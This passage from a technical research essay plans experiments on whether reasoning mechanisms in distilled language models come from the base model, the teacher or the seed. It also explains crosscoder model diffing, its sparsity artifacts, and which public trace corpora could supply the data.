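Each origin predicts a different pattern in other models:

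| Origin | Base model before training | Same teacher, new seed | Different teacher, same base | Same teacher, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Present | Present | Present | May be absent |
| Any long reasoning | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| One teacher's traces | Absent | Present | Absent or different | Present |
| Random seed | Absent | Absent or different | Absent or different | Absent or different |

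A mechanism can also have more than one origin. For example, the base model may supply a signal while the teacher's traces determine how the student responds to it. The researcher therefore has to test the signal and the response separately.

### Which students to train

A small version of the experiment would use one set of questions, two teachers, two base models and three seeds, which makes 12 students. Yang and colleagues needed about 7 hours on eight GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter student on 5,000 traces, so training all 12 would take very roughly 670 GPU-hours.

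Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would be good base models because Meta and Alibaba released them before R1 existed. Newer base models may already have been trained on R1's traces from the web, which would make it harder to tell whether a mechanism came from the base model or the teacher.

A researcher should draw a new sample of the teacher's traces for each fine-tuning seed, since two samples from R1 are equally good examples of its habits. Yang and colleagues varied the sample but not the seed.

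The experiment also needs students trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions, with no teacher. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* is an example of this control, because it applied both training methods to the same base models with the same data. If the reinforcement-trained student has the mechanism, a teacher isn't necessary for it. Its absence is harder to interpret. DAPO-32B hardly ever wrote "wait", for example, so a model like it may lack a "wait" mechanism because it rarely uses the word.

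Fine-tuning can also have large side effects. In that study, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of everyday knowledge from 77.6 to 30.1, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76.1. Some of the internal differences between two such models may therefore be unrelated to reasoning.

The last control separates a teacher's wording from its reasoning steps. A language model rewrites R1's traces in gpt-oss's style and gpt-oss's traces in R1's style, keeping every step and calculation. If the mechanism appears wherever R1's wording does, it probably comes from the phrasing, which earlier experiments suggest students can do without. If it appears with R1's steps instead, it comes from the reasoning in the traces. The comparison traces should go through the same rewriting model, with instructions to keep their original style, because rewriting will add that model's own stylistic patterns.

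### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, three on traces from R1-0528 and three on traces from gpt-oss-120b, with a different seed each time. All six then process the same text, half from each teacher, with labels marking where the writer backtracks. The researcher calculates a backtracking vector for each student and compares the vectors in pairs:

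| Pair of students | Number of pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on R1-0528 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Both trained on gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 0.90 |
| One of each | 9 | 0.74 |

The same-teacher pairs provide a baseline for interpreting the similarity of 0.74 for different-teacher pairs. They average 0.91, so changing the teacher lowers the similarity by 0.17. If they had averaged 0.75, there would be no sign of a teacher effect.

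Three seeds per teacher are barely enough. There are 10 ways to divide six students into two groups of three, so even if the teacher made no difference, grouping them by teacher would show the largest gap one time in 10. Repeating the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and getting the same result would reduce that chance to one in 100. The researcher would have to compare vectors within each base model, because Llama and Qwen activations have different dimensions.

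The next step is to steer each model with the other models' vectors. This table gives the increase in backtracking steps per 100 steps. Two students with the same teacher have different seeds.

| Source of the vector | Effect on the base model | Effect on an R1-0528 student | Effect on a gpt-oss student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| R1-0528 student | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-oss student | 0 | 9 | 4 |
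| Random direction | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The change in backtracking depends on which model receives the vector and hardly at all on which model the vector came from, so the difference in direction between the two teachers' students has little effect. These results would suggest that the signal comes from the base model and that the teacher affects how strongly the student responds to it. If the gpt-oss vector had moved the R1-0528 student by only 2, as a random direction does, the signal itself would probably be specific to the teacher.

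The researcher should scale all the vectors to the same size and count changes of approach, whatever words introduce them. Counting only "Wait" would miss the changes that a gpt-oss student introduces with "Check".

The choice of test questions matters too. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* switched off 50 features it had identified in a reinforcement-trained Qwen3-4B, which made the model fail 14–46% of the test questions, depending on the subject. But the trained model had answered all of these questions correctly and its base model had not, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score or raise the base model's. Changing 50 random features would show how much of the effect came from the choice of questions.

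To steer a Llama student with a Qwen student's vector, the researcher first has to translate it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes one method, which uses a crosscoder to give each shared feature a direction in both models. To translate a vector from Llama to Qwen, the researcher finds the shared features whose Llama directions are closest to it, then takes a weighted average of their Qwen directions. A flattery vector translated this way made Qwen respond much as Llama had. If a translated vector fails, the crosscoder may be the cause, so the researcher should again use students with the same teacher but different base models as the baseline.

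### Comparing all the students in one crosscoder

A crosscoder can also find differences that nobody thought to label. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. If $a_m$ is the activation of model $m$ on a token, the crosscoder calculates one set of feature activations $f$ for all the models and uses it to reconstruct each model's activation:

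$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_m a_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_m = D_m f + c_m.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_m$ is the model's encoder and $D_m$ is its decoder. Column $k$ of the decoder, $d_{m,k}$, is the direction that feature $k$ adds to model $m$'s activation. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_m \lVert a_m - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k \sum_m \lVert d_{m,k} \rVert.$$

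The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive by penalizing each active feature in proportion to the length of its directions.

If a feature matters to only one model, its directions in the others should shrink towards zero. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* turns this into a model attribution score, which is each model's share of the feature's total decoder size:

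$$\text{MAS}_{m,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{m,k} \rVert_1}{\sum_{m'} \lVert d_{m',k} \rVert_1}.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. When models differ in width, Yu and colleagues first divide each value by the square root of the model's number of dimensions.

A crosscoder trained on a base model and four of its students would ideally give these scores:

| Origin of the feature | Base | R1, seed 1 | R1, seed 2 | gpt-oss, seed 1 | gpt-oss, seed 2 |
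|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Any long reasoning | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R1's traces | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Random seed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single crosscoder needs to be trained on all five models, because separately trained crosscoders may learn different features, and feature 2,026 in one may not match feature 2,026 in another.

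### How an L1 penalty creates false differences

Real scores are less reliable than this because a crosscoder's L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can happen.

One of them is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a model's direction to zero even though the feature contributes to that model's activation. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to a student's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. With $f_k$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, the crosscoder learns a direction of length $d$ for each model that minimises $(1.0 - d)^2 + d$ for the student and $(0.4 - d)^2 + d$ for the base model. The best lengths are 0.5 for the student and 0 for the base model, because raising the base model's length to 0.1 would lower its error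 by only 0.07 (from 0.16 to 0.09) and add 0.1 to the penalty. The student's attribution score is therefore 1, although its real share is 0.71.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two copies, one for each model. If the feature has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 in both models, the shared version adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the loss. The two copies add 2 × 1 = 2 each, which also totals 4. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder can learn the copies, which makes one shared concept look like two differences between the models.

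To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take each feature that looks specific to the fine-tuned model and find the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits a target $y$ over many tokens:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_k(x_i)\, d_k - y_i \rVert^2.$$

The target is either a model's reconstruction or the error that remains when the feature is left out. The researcher calculates $\beta$ for both models and divides the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means the models share it. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, an L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model, but most failed this test.

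The remedy they recommend, BatchTopK, has no penalty on the length of directions. It keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, with a fixed average number per token. A shared feature uses one of these activations instead of the two that separate copies would need, so training favors the shared version.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* used an L1 penalty and found many new features after fine-tuning, while Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK and found none. The choice of method may help explain this difference. The L1 penalty could have inflated the number of new features, but it can't easily explain why fine-tuning produced far more of them than reinforcement learning did, since both comparisons used it.

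### How crosscoders miss real differences

BatchTopK doesn't remove the opposite bias, which favors shared features over those specific to one model. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models, for a total of 1.2, is favored over a feature that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. When the crosscoder has limited room for features, it may leave out the one that distinguishes the models.

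The same competition affects the exclusive features that the crosscoder does learn. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. A feature that helps only one model has to explain more of that model's activations to be learned, which makes it harder to interpret.

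Newer crosscoders reduce this competition in different ways:

- Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 4% of the features to be shared and gave them a much lower penalty. The remaining exclusive features were less active and easier to interpret.
- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves some features for each model and prevents them from helping to reconstruct the other. In a simulation with known answers, this found more of the real differences but usually also produced more false ones.
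- Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for predicting the difference between two models' activations. Only the non-shared features can reduce this loss, and they have their own limit on how many can be active.

Kassem and colleagues designed their method for narrow fine-tuning, which often causes small internal changes. It could suit a comparison between students of R1 and students of QwQ-32B, which may differ only slightly. However, a crosscoder that reserves features for each model will fill at least some of them even if the models don't differ in any important way. The researcher should also run the crosscoder on two students trained with the same teacher but different seeds, and count only the differences beyond those found in that comparison.

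A real difference between features may still be superficial. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues warn that they haven't established whether such differences reflect how the models process information, so the researcher still needs to test important features by steering.

### When students use the same features differently

Attribution scores don't measure how often each model uses a feature. To measure that, the September 2026 study by Yu and colleagues put the same student in both student positions of the crosscoder. Leaving one position empty doesn't work, because the student's activations before and after training differed by only 7–12%. As a result, training the crosscoder determined the sum of the two student encoders but left much of their difference at its random starting values. The features marked as active with one position empty overlapped by only about 30% with those marked as active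 with both filled.

The study also shows that a student can become much more accurate while using mostly the same features. Distillation from JustRL raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average on three maths tests from 41.6 to 56.6, closing 80% of the gap to the teacher, but the features the student used on a typical token changed by only about 12%.

JustRL's and the student's next-token predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "maybe" and "So", where the difference was 3.0 to 3.6 times the average. This may explain why features for these words were among those that changed most.

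The three teachers didn't have equal influence, however. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised its student's score by only 1.9 points and changed the student's next-token probabilities about a tenth as much as JustRL did. The smaller internal changes with that teacher may therefore show only that the student learned less. A fair comparison should include students at several stages of training, matched by how much they have learned. Yu and colleagues also trained only one student per teacher in this comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between random seeds.

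Their method would be useful in the larger experiment because it can analyze students that the crosscoder never trained on. The crosscoder reconstructed activations equally well for two such students and the two it had trained on, explaining about 76% of the variance in each case. But these students were all closely related, and students of R1 and gpt-oss might differ too much for the method to work. Half of the crosscoder's training text came from OpenThoughts-114K, which R1 wrote, so a crosscoder for comparing teachers should train on equal amounts of text from each.

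### Which public corpora could supply the traces?

Two public corpora contain answers from several teachers to the same questions:

| Corpus | Teachers with public traces | Shared questions | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 11, including R1-0528, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b | 5,000, with three traces from each teacher | Only maths, and small |
| Tian and colleagues | AM-Thinking-v1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.89 million in several subjects | R1's answers not released, and heavy filtering |

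The corpus from Yang and colleagues is the better choice for a first experiment. It includes the teachers that matter most here, and its three sets of traces per teacher could supply the three seeds. If a trace went over 31,000 tokens, they had the teacher generate a new one, up to ten times, so the corpus slightly under-represents very long traces.

R1-0528 and QwQ-32B produced Llama students with similar maths scores, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain an internal difference between those students. gpt-oss-120b has a more distinctive style, but its Llama student scored much lower. If the researcher includes gpt-oss-120b, it would help to compare its student with another on problems both can solve, and to train both on more traces than this corpus provides.

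Tian and colleagues filtered the larger corpus in ways that could hide the patterns the experiment is meant to detect. They repeated each question until the teacher's answer passed an automatic check. They also removed traces to which another language model assigned too low a probability, with a separate threshold for each teacher, and 20-token sequences that occurred more than 20 times. Repeated phrases and unusual wording help distinguish one teacher from another, so this filtering may have made the teachers look more alike than they are.

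Researchers can also match two existing corpora by question, as Du and colleagues did for R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. This can provide many more traces, but only for questions that passed both corpora's filters. The corpora may also differ in prompts, sampling settings and length limits, which the researcher would have to check before attributing a difference to the teacher.
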